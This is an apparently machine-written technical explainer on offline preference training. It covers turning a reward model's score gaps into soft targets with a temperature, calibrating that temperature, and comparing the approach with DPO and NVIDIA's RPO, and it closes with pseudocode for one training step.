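# Soft preference targets from a pretrained reward model in offline alignment training

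## What does a reader need to know about preference training first?

Training on soft preference targets starts with a pretrained reward model, a separate network that scores two responses to the same prompt. A sigmoid function turns the scaled difference between the scores into a probability that the first response is better. A language model then trains offline, on a fixed collection of such pairs, to reproduce that probability, with binary cross-entropy as the loss.

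The method combines the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then use reinforcement learning to push a language model towards high-scoring responses. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. A formula that converts a reward function into a language model and back again connects the two methods.

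### Preference pairs and the models that use them

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a record of which response won. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which labellers read a prompt with two candidate responses and pick one, or mark on a scale how strongly they prefer it. Most of the information about the strength of the preference is then lost. Anthropic's early work, for example, collected judgements on an eight-point scale but reduced each one to a binary signal before training a reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The result is a hard label, a record that one response won, which training treats as a preference probability of exactly 1.

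A preference label shows only which of two responses was judged better, and Lambert points out that both can be wrong. Not every label comes from a person choosing between two texts. For mathematics, developers can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, developers paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one.

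The policy is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Its logarithm is therefore a sum, which can be computed for an existing response without generating any text. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training began, usually after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Preference training measures how far the policy moves from this copy.

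A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers typically build one from a language model by adding a small linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token to a score.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Labellers supply winners, while a reward model has to supply scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is exp(r), this gives

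P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−Δr)), where Δr = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) is the score gap. That expression is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), at z = Δr. So

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(Δr).

Fitting the reward model is then a matter of maximum likelihood: find the scores under which the recorded winners were most probable. With the winner listed first, the loss for one pair is

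−log σ(Δr).

If a reward model scores both responses equally, its loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower. Lambert notes that developers commonly train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Treating a preference as a probability suits the data because people disagree. According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement between annotators caps the accuracy of any reward model at 60 to 70% on older preference test sets.

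The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 imply a preference probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to a reward function leaves all its preference probabilities unchanged. A single score therefore means little, and comparing scores across prompts is risky because the training loss doesn't fix the zero point for each prompt. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling every score in the example doubles the gap and raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, so the soft-target method needs a temperature τ to set the scale.

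### Reward with a penalty for drifting

RLHF uses the reward model to improve the policy, though not by maximising the score alone. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that pure reward maximisation collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution, with its probability piled on whatever scores highest. The usual objective subtracts a penalty:

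maximise E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps its responses varied.

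This objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines of algebra. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref. The product π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), with the sum running over every possible response y, makes it one. Call the result π_r:

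π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

We now minimise KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_r, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian updating. In *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π_r is the posterior.

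Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 0.40. With β = 0.5, the penalty is weaker and this probability rises to 0.65.

Calculating π_r this way is impractical because the partition function Z(x) sums over every text the model could write. RLHF avoids this sum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy with reinforcement learning.

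### The implicit margin and the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a different way round: read the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) is still there. But it depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is exactly the sort of added constant that the Bradley-Terry model ignores. Write the equation once for y₁ and once for y₂, subtract the second from the first, and the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

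r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)).

Everything on the right is now computable. For any policy π, optimal or not, the same expression defines the implicit margin:

m = β · ( log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

The margin m measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the first response than that of the second, relative to the reference model. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the first response's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.65, a log-ratio of 1.18, and the second's fell from 0.8 to 0.35, a log-ratio of −0.82. The difference between the log-ratios is 2, and multiplying it by β gives m = 1, which equals the reward gap the example started with.

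So every policy carries an implied set of reward differences, and with them an implied preference probability, p = σ(m). (Hence the subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.) DPO fits that probability to the labels directly. It takes the reward model's training loss and puts m where Δr stood. With the winner listed first, the loss for one pair is

−log p = −log σ(m).

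Each evaluation needs four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models, the policy and the reference. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so m = 0 and p = 0.5 for every pair. Gradient descent then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

A reward model gives a score gap for a pair of responses, and a policy gives an implicit margin for the same pair. Because these are the same kind of quantity, the reward model's output can serve as a training target for the policy without reinforcement learning.

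### Binary cross-entropy

The DPO loss has room for a winner and a loser but not for a target such as 0.8. The more general loss is binary cross-entropy, which compares a target probability q with a model's probability p:

H(q, p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

When the target q is 0.8, the model's loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50. The loss rises to 0.59 at p = 0.6 and to 0.64 at p = 0.95, so it penalizes both underconfidence and overconfidence.

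If q = 1, the second term is zero and the loss is −log p, which is the DPO loss. DPO is therefore binary cross-entropy with every target set to 1. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) builds its method from this reading. Soft-target training keeps p = σ(m) and replaces the 1 with q = σ(Δr/τ), the pretrained reward model's probability for the pair.

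### A short history

The phrase "soft targets" comes from work on compressing neural networks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network on the class probabilities of a large one, its soft targets, instead of on the correct answers alone. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. When recognising handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained normally and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and his colleagues controlled the softness with a temperature, a number that divides the network's raw outputs, and raised it until the probabilities were suitably spread out.

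Part of their explanation was that the relative probabilities of wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. A preference pair has only two possible outcomes, so there is only one wrong answer, with no others to compare it to. The student can still learn how confident the teacher is, which can differ from pair to pair.

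DPO, published in May 2023, was appealing partly because it skipped the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can damage the policy. Other researchers were already using reward models offline. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (August 2023), a reward model scores a fixed set of responses and the language model then trains on the scored data, for instance on only some of the responses or with each response weighted by its reward.

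In 2024 several groups put reward scores back into DPO-style training. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, trained the policy so that its implicit margin matched the score gap of an explicit reward model. They noted that the extra computation is modest, because the reward model scores the data only once, before policy training begins, and scoring a text is much faster than generating one. Their loss was the squared difference between the margin and the gap rather than a cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues independently arrived at a loss of the same form that year, and Gao and colleagues studied it for online training under the name REBEL. Others used probabilities. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on soft labels spread over more than two responses.

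DP3O (Zhang et al., 2026) blends the ordinary DPO loss with the binary cross-entropy between a preference model's probability and σ(m). It fits the preference model to the same pairs it then uses to train the policy. A pretrained reward model can add information from outside those pairs, since it is often trained on other, larger collections of preferences.

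## How is a score gap turned into a preference probability, and how sharp should it be?

The conversion happens before the policy's training begins and needs only the reward model and some arithmetic. For each prompt x with responses y₁ and y₂, a developer takes these steps:

1. Run the pretrained reward model once on each response, giving r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂).
2. Subtract the second score from the first. The result is the score gap Δr.
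3. Divide the gap by the temperature τ, a positive number that stays the same for every pair.
4. Apply the sigmoid. The result is the soft target, q = σ(Δr/τ).
5. Store q with the prompt and the two responses.

If a pair has scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the gap is 0.8, and at τ = 1 the target is σ(0.8) = 0.690. At τ = 0.5, the scaled gap is 1.6 and the target is 0.832. At τ = 0.25, the scaled gap is 3.2 and the target is 0.961. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.25 changes the target from a mild preference to a near-certainty for the same scores.

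The procedure needs no record of which response won, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of the gap and turns q into 1 − q, which carries the same information. It makes sense to keep the two raw scores as well, as *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does in the offline version of its algorithm. Trying a new temperature then takes a division and a sigmoid per pair instead of another pass through the reward model.

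### Sharpening

Write P = σ(Δr) for the Bradley-Terry probability, which is the target at τ = 1. The odds on the first response are P / (1 − P) = exp(Δr). Dividing the gap by τ changes the odds to exp(Δr/τ), which is the old odds raised to the power 1/τ. Turning the new odds back into a probability gives

q = P^(1/τ) / (P^(1/τ) + (1 − P)^(1/τ)).

Dividing the gap by τ is the same as raising both Bradley-Terry probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to 1. When τ is below 1, the power is above 1 and shrinks the smaller probability by a larger factor than the bigger one, which is why this is called "sharpening". In the example, squaring 0.690 and 0.310 gives 0.476 and 0.096, and 0.476 / (0.476 + 0.096) is 0.832, as before.

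When 1/τ is a whole number n, q can be interpreted using n independent labellers who each pick the first response with probability P. If they all agree, the probability that they all picked the first response is exactly q. For example, when τ = 0.25 and P = 0.690, there are four labellers and the target is 0.961.

As the temperature τ approaches 0, the target q approaches 1 for any positive gap and 0 for any negative one. Training on these hard labels is DPO with labels from a reward model. As τ grows, every target approaches 0.5, and a tie gives 0.5 at every temperature. No positive τ changes which response the target favours, so the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response is the same at all temperatures.

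The temperature also determines which differences between pairs survive in the targets:

| Score gap | τ = 4 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.506 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.731 |
| 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.690 | 0.832 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| 3.0 | 0.679 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At τ = 1, gaps of 0.8 and 3.0 give clearly different targets. At τ = 0.1, both targets are 1.000 to three decimal places, and only near-ties still get graded targets. As a rule of thumb, any gap wider than 3τ gives a target above 0.95.

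### The same temperature under other names

Papers use several symbols for this setting. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced its version of the method as Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which multiplies the score gap by a coefficient η, so η = 1/τ. Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, use the same symbol. The RPO loss is the KL divergence between the target and the policy's probability, KL(q ‖ p) = H(q, p) − H(q, q). H(q, q) doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising the cross-entropy H(q, p).

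*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents EXO, which divides rewards by β_r. Their β_r is τ here, and their β_π is β. Their plain β is easy to misread, because it is the product of β_r and β_π. EXO reverses the direction of the KL divergence, but Ji and colleagues also test a generalised DPO loss, which for two responses is the cross-entropy between q and p.

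*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gap in ratings by a "rationality coefficient" γ, which equals 1/τ. A chooser with γ = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large γ always picks the better response.

### What is a gap of one point worth?

For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, τ = 1 is the natural starting point, because that loss makes the score gap an estimate of the log-odds. A gap of 1 then means odds of about 2.7 to 1. However, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens on pairs the model already ranks correctly, so a model that overfits its training pairs may produce gaps that are too wide on new ones.

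Other reward models don't learn log-odds. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, NVIDIA trained a linear layer to predict human ratings of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of the five predictions gives the overall score. NVIDIA found that regression was better than pairwise ranking at separating real helpfulness from length, and at capturing small differences between similar responses. But a one-point gap from such a model only means that it predicts a rating one point higher. The regression loss doesn't determine whether 60% or 95% of people would prefer the higher-rated response, so that has to be measured separately.

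A reward model can also take its scale from another language model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, have GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B score both responses, then train a small reward model to reproduce the difference by squared error. If the larger model scored out of 100 instead of 10, the small model's gaps would be about ten times as wide. Its ranking of responses could be identical, but at τ = 1 a target of 0.690 would become 0.9997. (Zhou and colleagues call part of their procedure "self-calibrated scoring". This means that the larger model sees the rejected response's score while it scores an improved version, and has nothing to do with matching preference frequencies.)

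A lemma in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) supports τ = 1 for regression models only if the ratings are already log-odds. It shows that a small squared error on ratings implies a small error in pairwise probabilities. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so an error of ε in the gap shifts σ(Δr) by at most ε/4. But the lemma defines the true probability as the sigmoid of the gap between the labelled ratings. If those ratings aren't log-odds, even a regression model that predicts them perfectly gives the wrong probabilities.

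Sharpening makes the target more sensitive to scoring errors. With a temperature τ, the same bound becomes ε/(4τ), so a scoring error of 0.2 can move the target by at most 0.05 at τ = 1 but by nearly 0.5 at τ = 0.1.

Kim and colleagues had to choose a scale, γ, for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. They plot the target for four values of γ. For a one-point gap, it is 0.62 at γ = 0.5, 0.75 at γ = 1.1, 0.90 at γ = 2.2 and 0.99 at γ = 4.4. About 35% of the pairs differ by more than two points, and at γ = 2.2 their targets are all above 0.98, which makes them practically hard labels. The 6% of pairs with equal ratings have a target of 0.5 for any γ.

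### Calibration, and how to fit τ

Held-out human preferences can settle the scale. The standard to aim for is calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For preferences, *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the condition as

P(y₁ wins | q = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

People should prefer the first response in 70% of the pairs with a target of 0.7. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), applications that need calibrated confidence, such as safety gating, need an extra calibration layer on top of a Bradley-Terry reward model. Temperature scaling, which divides the score gap by a fitted τ, is about the simplest such layer.

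To fit τ, a developer needs labelled pairs that the reward model did not train on, preferably with prompts and responses like those in the policy's training set. The reward model scores each pair, and Δrᵢ is the gap for pair i with the human-preferred response listed first. The best τ minimises

L(τ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(Δrᵢ/τ),

where N is the number of pairs. This is the loss used to train Bradley-Terry reward models, except that the network is now frozen and only one number can change. In terms of 1/τ it is a logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept. It has a single minimum that any simple search will find, provided that the reward model is right on balance and wrong on at least some pairs.

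Suppose a reward model scores 200 held-out pairs. In 100 of them the score gap is 1 point, and labellers prefer the higher-scored response 60 times. In the other 100 the gap is 3 points, and labellers prefer the higher-scored response 80 times. At τ = 1, the targets for the higher-scored responses are 0.73 and 0.95, far above the labellers' rates of 0.60 and 0.80. The loss on these pairs is lowest at about τ = 2.2, where the targets are 0.61 and 0.80.

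Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size. In the example, the error is 0.14 at τ = 1 and below 0.01 at τ = 2.2.

Choosing τ by minimising this error would be a mistake, though. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that score individual reasoning steps, warns that binned measures can reward a collapsed predictor, because one that always returns the dataset's average has zero error. A huge τ has the same effect when preference pairs are in random order. Every target is close to 0.5 and the first response wins half the time, so the error is near zero even though the targets barely distinguish better responses from worse ones.

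The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, avoids this problem. Lower is better, and in the example the score is 0.250 for a constant 0.5, 0.220 at τ = 1 and 0.200 at τ = 2.2. The loss L(τ) also penalizes targets that don't separate easy pairs from hard ones.

A single τ scales all score gaps by the same factor, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. Kim and colleagues found that pattern in a DPO-trained policy when they used its implicit margin to predict preferences.

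Pooling can also hide errors. In an example from *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster predicts a 0.3 chance of rain under two different weather patterns, but it rains 20% of the time under one and 40% under the other. The errors cancel in a test that pools the two. In preference data, the two patterns might be coding questions and requests for personal advice. Calibration is therefore worth checking separately for each kind of prompt, perhaps with a separate τ fitted for each.

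The fitted τ also depends on whether each label records one labeller's choice or a majority vote. If 70% of labellers favour the first response, the calibrated target is 0.70 for one labeller's choice and 0.78 for the majority vote of three. Fitting to majority votes therefore gives a lower τ for the same reward model and responses.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

There are few published measurements, and they don't all measure the same thing. Thies and colleagues applied their framework to reward models used for RLHF and found that calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy. Models that rank responses well therefore tend to give better-calibrated probabilities, but not always. Thies and colleagues leave the downstream effects of miscalibration to future work.

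*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy and calibration error for three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%. A model trained to predict a probability distribution over quality ratings reached 81.0% and 10.6%, and a version with further fine-tuning reached 90.9% and 5.2%. Accuracy and calibration improved together, as the correlation would suggest. But the calibration error concerns whether a response is bad, normal or good, so a model could do well on it and still have badly scaled gaps between pairs of responses.

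Kim and colleagues measured pairwise probabilities for trained policies rather than separate reward models. On the part of RewardBench drawn from older human preference datasets, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO had a calibration error of 0.198. The same model trained instead on soft targets from rating gaps had an error of 0.097 and was more accurate, at 67.7% against 58.3%.

A developer who wants calibrated targets has to fit the temperature τ to the reward model they use, because none of these results gives a value for any particular model.

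### Calibrated or deliberately sharper?

A calibrated target best predicts what a labeller would choose, but it may not be the best target for training a policy. Developers often use a temperature well below the calibrated one.

The argument for keeping targets calibrated is that they preserve information about disagreement. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, a target of 0.6 reflects that split. Thies and colleagues consider this desirable for pluralistic alignment, where a model should distinguish consensus from controversy. NVIDIA softened its targets for a more practical reason. Some rejected responses in its data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, but DPO still pushed the two apart, "unlearning" good responses in the process. Strong sharpening would bring that problem back, and it also amplifies errors in the scores.

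One argument for sharpening is that labels contain mistakes as well as real disagreement. Suppose one of two answers is plainly correct, but 30% of labellers choose the other because they misread the question or click carelessly. The calibrated target is 0.7, and a policy that matches it has learned the labellers' error rate along with their judgement. A developer who cares about the correct answer has good reason to want a target closer to 1. But sharpening can't distinguish these mistakes from real differences in taste, so it raises a target of 0.7 by the same amount in either case.

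At the start of training, the policy's preference probability is 0.5 for every pair, so targets of 0.52 or 0.55 leave very little to learn. A regression model whose scores are close together will produce many such targets at τ = 1. Sharper targets train the policy toward wider margins, although a smaller β also lets it move further from the reference model.

Ji and colleagues give a clear example of deliberate sharpening. In one experiment, the policy completes film reviews, and the reward is the log-odds that a classifier assigns to a review being positive. At τ = 1, the target is the probability that the first review is the positive one, given that exactly one of the two is positive and treating them as independent. For reviews with a 0.9 and a 0.8 chance of being positive, this is 0.69. Ji and colleagues used τ = 0.1, which raises the target to 0.9997, so they were clearly not trying to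 keep the classifier's uncertainty.

They also varied the temperature τ from 0.1 to 1.0 on a dialogue task, keeping β at 0.5. Lower temperatures gave higher win rates according to the reward model, as one would expect when the policy follows the reward more closely. They recommended a low τ with a moderate β, such as τ = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

A further test held the product of τ and β at 0.05 and compared four combinations. GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 57.5% of the time at τ = 1, 59.5% at τ = 0.5, 60.0% at τ = 0.1 and 52.0% at τ = 0.05. The paper's GPT-4 evaluations use 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The first three results are indistinguishable, and even the drop at τ = 0.05 is only weak evidence of a real difference. The tests of τ used the EXO loss, and the best temperature for cross-entropy may be different.

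Kim and colleagues took a third approach, tuning γ for validation accuracy rather than calibrating the targets or sharpening them on principle. This must be the trained model's accuracy, since rescaling the gaps cannot change which response has the higher rating. Tuning this way selects the targets that train the model to predict preferences most accurately, and those targets may or may not be calibrated.

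### The Nemotron-4 340B recipe and its successors

NVIDIA used soft targets to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a chat model with 340 billion parameters. NVIDIA first collected about 10,000 human-annotated examples, the HelpSteer2 dataset, and used them to train the regression reward model described above. The reward model scored 92.0% overall on RewardBench, the highest score at the time.

The reward model then ranked most of the preference data, which was largely synthetic. Several intermediate models wrote responses to each prompt. If a prompt had a correct answer or an automatic check, as in mathematics, NVIDIA used that to pick the winner. For other prompts, it at first asked a language model to compare the responses, then switched to the reward model, which was much better at judging responses that were hard to tell apart. On RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, the reward model's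 accuracy was 87%, compared with 54% for the language model.

Preference training began with DPO on 160,000 examples. NVIDIA saw the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall, even when the chosen ones were good, and saw gains on one benchmark come with losses on another. It added a small supervised loss on the chosen responses to limit these problems. It then ran RPO on 300,000 examples with looser quality filtering, using the DPO checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference model. NVIDIA fixed η at 1, tuned β between 0.001 and 1, and kept the supervised loss with a weight of 0.00001. It ran three rounds of RPO, and each later round used the previous round's checkpoint for both roles. The first round improved the model on all tasks, and the later rounds improved it further.

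Fixing η at 1 means τ = 1 on a scale built from ratings, so nothing in the recipe calibrates the targets. Sun and colleagues later used the same reward model and searched much sharper settings:

| Work | Setting in its own notation | τ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | η = 1 | 1 | tuned, 0.001 to 1 |
| Sun and colleagues, offline | η tuned, 1 to 100 | 0.01 to 1 | tuned, 0.001 to 0.01 |
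| Sun and colleagues, online | η tuned, 10 to 30 | 0.03 to 0.1 | tuned, 0.003 to 0.01 |
| Ji and colleagues, film reviews | β_r = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ji and colleagues, other tasks | β_r = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The temperatures in the last two rows are not comparable with those above them, because the reward models have different scales. The results of Sun and colleagues give a rough estimate of the NVIDIA reward model's scale. Their 8-billion-parameter model had an average score of 5.28 before preference training and 5.50 after DPO, and the DPO version scored higher on 70.5% of test prompts. If the score differences between the two versions are roughly normally distributed, they have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The 70-billion-parameter results give nearly the same estimate.

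A gap of 0.4 gives a target of 0.60 at η = 1, 0.98 at η = 10 and 1.00 at η = 100. So for pairs like these, η = 1 gives very soft targets, while the top of the search range is practically equivalent to DPO. The pairs behind Nemotron-4 came from a mixture of models and may well have had wider gaps, which would have made the targets at η = 1 less soft.

NVIDIA then moved towards online training, using REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. This fits the advice of Sun and colleagues, who recommend repeated rounds of online training when a strong reward model is available, and offline RPO when there is enough human labelling to build a new preference dataset for each round.

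They also show that RLOO belongs to the same family as RPO but uses a squared difference instead of the KL divergence. With the squared loss, raising η has the same effect as lowering β proportionally, so they leave η at 1. This equivalence doesn't hold for the soft-target loss because of its sigmoid, so there they tune both η and β.

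## What does the cross-entropy loss make the model learn?

Once each pair has a stored target q, training compares it with the policy's own preference probability, p = σ(m). The loss for one pair is the binary cross-entropy

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Only p changes during training, and it depends on the policy only through the implicit margin m. The policy therefore learns from each pair how far to raise the probability of one response relative to the other.

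### The gradient

The loss is easier to differentiate in terms of m. Since −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(m)) − m and −log(1 − σ(m)) = log(1 + exp(m)), the two terms combine into

L = log(1 + exp(m)) − q·m.

The derivative of log(1 + exp(m)) is σ(m), which is p, so

dL/dm = p − q.

The margin is β times a difference of log-ratios, and the reference model's part of it is constant. Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is therefore β(∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)). Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, in the direction

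−∇L = β(q − p) · (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)).

A small step in the direction given by the last bracket always raises log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x), making the first response more likely relative to the second. The two log-probabilities can still rise or fall together, because similar responses share much of their wording. The factor β(q − p) sets the size and sign of the step.

At the start of training, p = 0.5 for every pair. For the pair with scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the initial pull q − p is 0.190 at τ = 1, 0.332 at τ = 0.5 and 0.461 at τ = 0.25. With a hard label, it is 0.5 for every pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes the hard-label case, where the pull is 1 − p. It shrinks as the margin grows but stays positive at any finite margin, so a hard label keeps pushing the two responses apart.

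With a soft target, the sign of q − p can change. Suppose the target is q = 0.690 and the policy has already reached p = 0.832, perhaps because of training on similar pairs. Then q − p = −0.142, and training on this pair lowers the probability of the first response relative to the second, even though the reward model prefers the first. A hard label would still raise it, with a weight of 1 − p = 0.168. Zhang and colleagues describe the update as correcting an underconfident policy when q > p and an overconfident one when q < p.

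If a pair's scores are tied, q = 0.5 and the pair contributes no gradient at first. But if training on other pairs shifts the policy towards one of the two responses, the tied pair's gradient moves it back towards the reference model's odds.

### The finite optimum and the loss floor

The gradient is zero when p = q. Since p = σ(m) and q = σ(Δr/τ), and the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, this happens only at

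m = Δr/τ.

The second derivative of the loss with respect to m is p(1 − p), which is always positive, so this point is the only minimum. Dividing by β gives the difference in log-ratios that the policy has to reach:

log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) = Δr/(τβ).

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. With β = 0.1, the example pair gives these values:

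| τ | Target q | Initial pull q − p | Optimal m | Optimal log-ratio gap | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.190 | 0.8 | 8 nats | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.332 | 1.6 | 16 nats | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.961 | 0.461 | 3.2 | 32 nats | 0.17 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0.500 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

A gap of 8 nats, here for a mild preference, changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 3,000. The change per token is small because these are probabilities of whole texts. If each response has 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly across all 400, each token's probability shifts by about 2%. At 32 nats, the shift is about 8% per token.

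These gaps measure change from the reference model, so the better response can still be less probable at the optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimal log-probability gap as the reference model's own gap plus the reward term, which here is Δr/(τβ). Suppose the reference model gives the better response a log-probability 20 nats below the other's. After successful training, it is still 12 nats below at τ = 1 and 4 nats below at τ = 0.5, but it is 12 nats above at τ = 0.25.

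Yang and colleagues see this as a defect in DPO and add a constraint that favours policies under which the preferred response is more probable. They acknowledge that RLHF can have the same outcome, as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The outcome isn't obviously bad, because the probability of a response falls quickly with its length, so a good long answer will often be less probable than a poor short one under any sensible policy.

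The last column of the table is the loss when p = q. It equals the entropy of the target,

H(q, q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

and it is above zero for any soft target. The loss starts at log 2 = 0.693 for every pair, whatever its target. At τ = 1, the example pair can therefore lower it by only 0.07 before the policy has learned everything the pair contains. At τ = 0.25 the possible fall is 0.53. A nearly flat loss curve may simply mean that the targets are soft, and comparing raw losses between temperatures tells a developer nothing about which run fits its targets better. Subtracting the average entropy of the targets fixes this. What remains is the average of KL(q ‖ p), which is zero exactly when the policy matches every target.

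### One training step

The following pseudocode performs one step on a batch of stored pairs. The function `logprob` adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, given the prompt.

```
total = 0
excess = 0

for (x, y1, y2, r1, r2) in batch:
    q = sigmoid((r1 - r2) / tau)        # fixed target, no gradient

    a1 = logprob(policy, x, y1) - logprob(reference, x, y1)
    a2 = logprob(policy, x, y2) - logprob(reference, x, y2)
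    m = beta * (a1 - a2)                # implicit margin

    loss = -q * logsigmoid(m) - (1 - q) * logsigmoid(-m)
    total = total + loss
    excess = excess + loss - entropy(q) # KL(q || p), for monitoring

update policy parameters to reduce total / batch_size
log excess / batch_size
```

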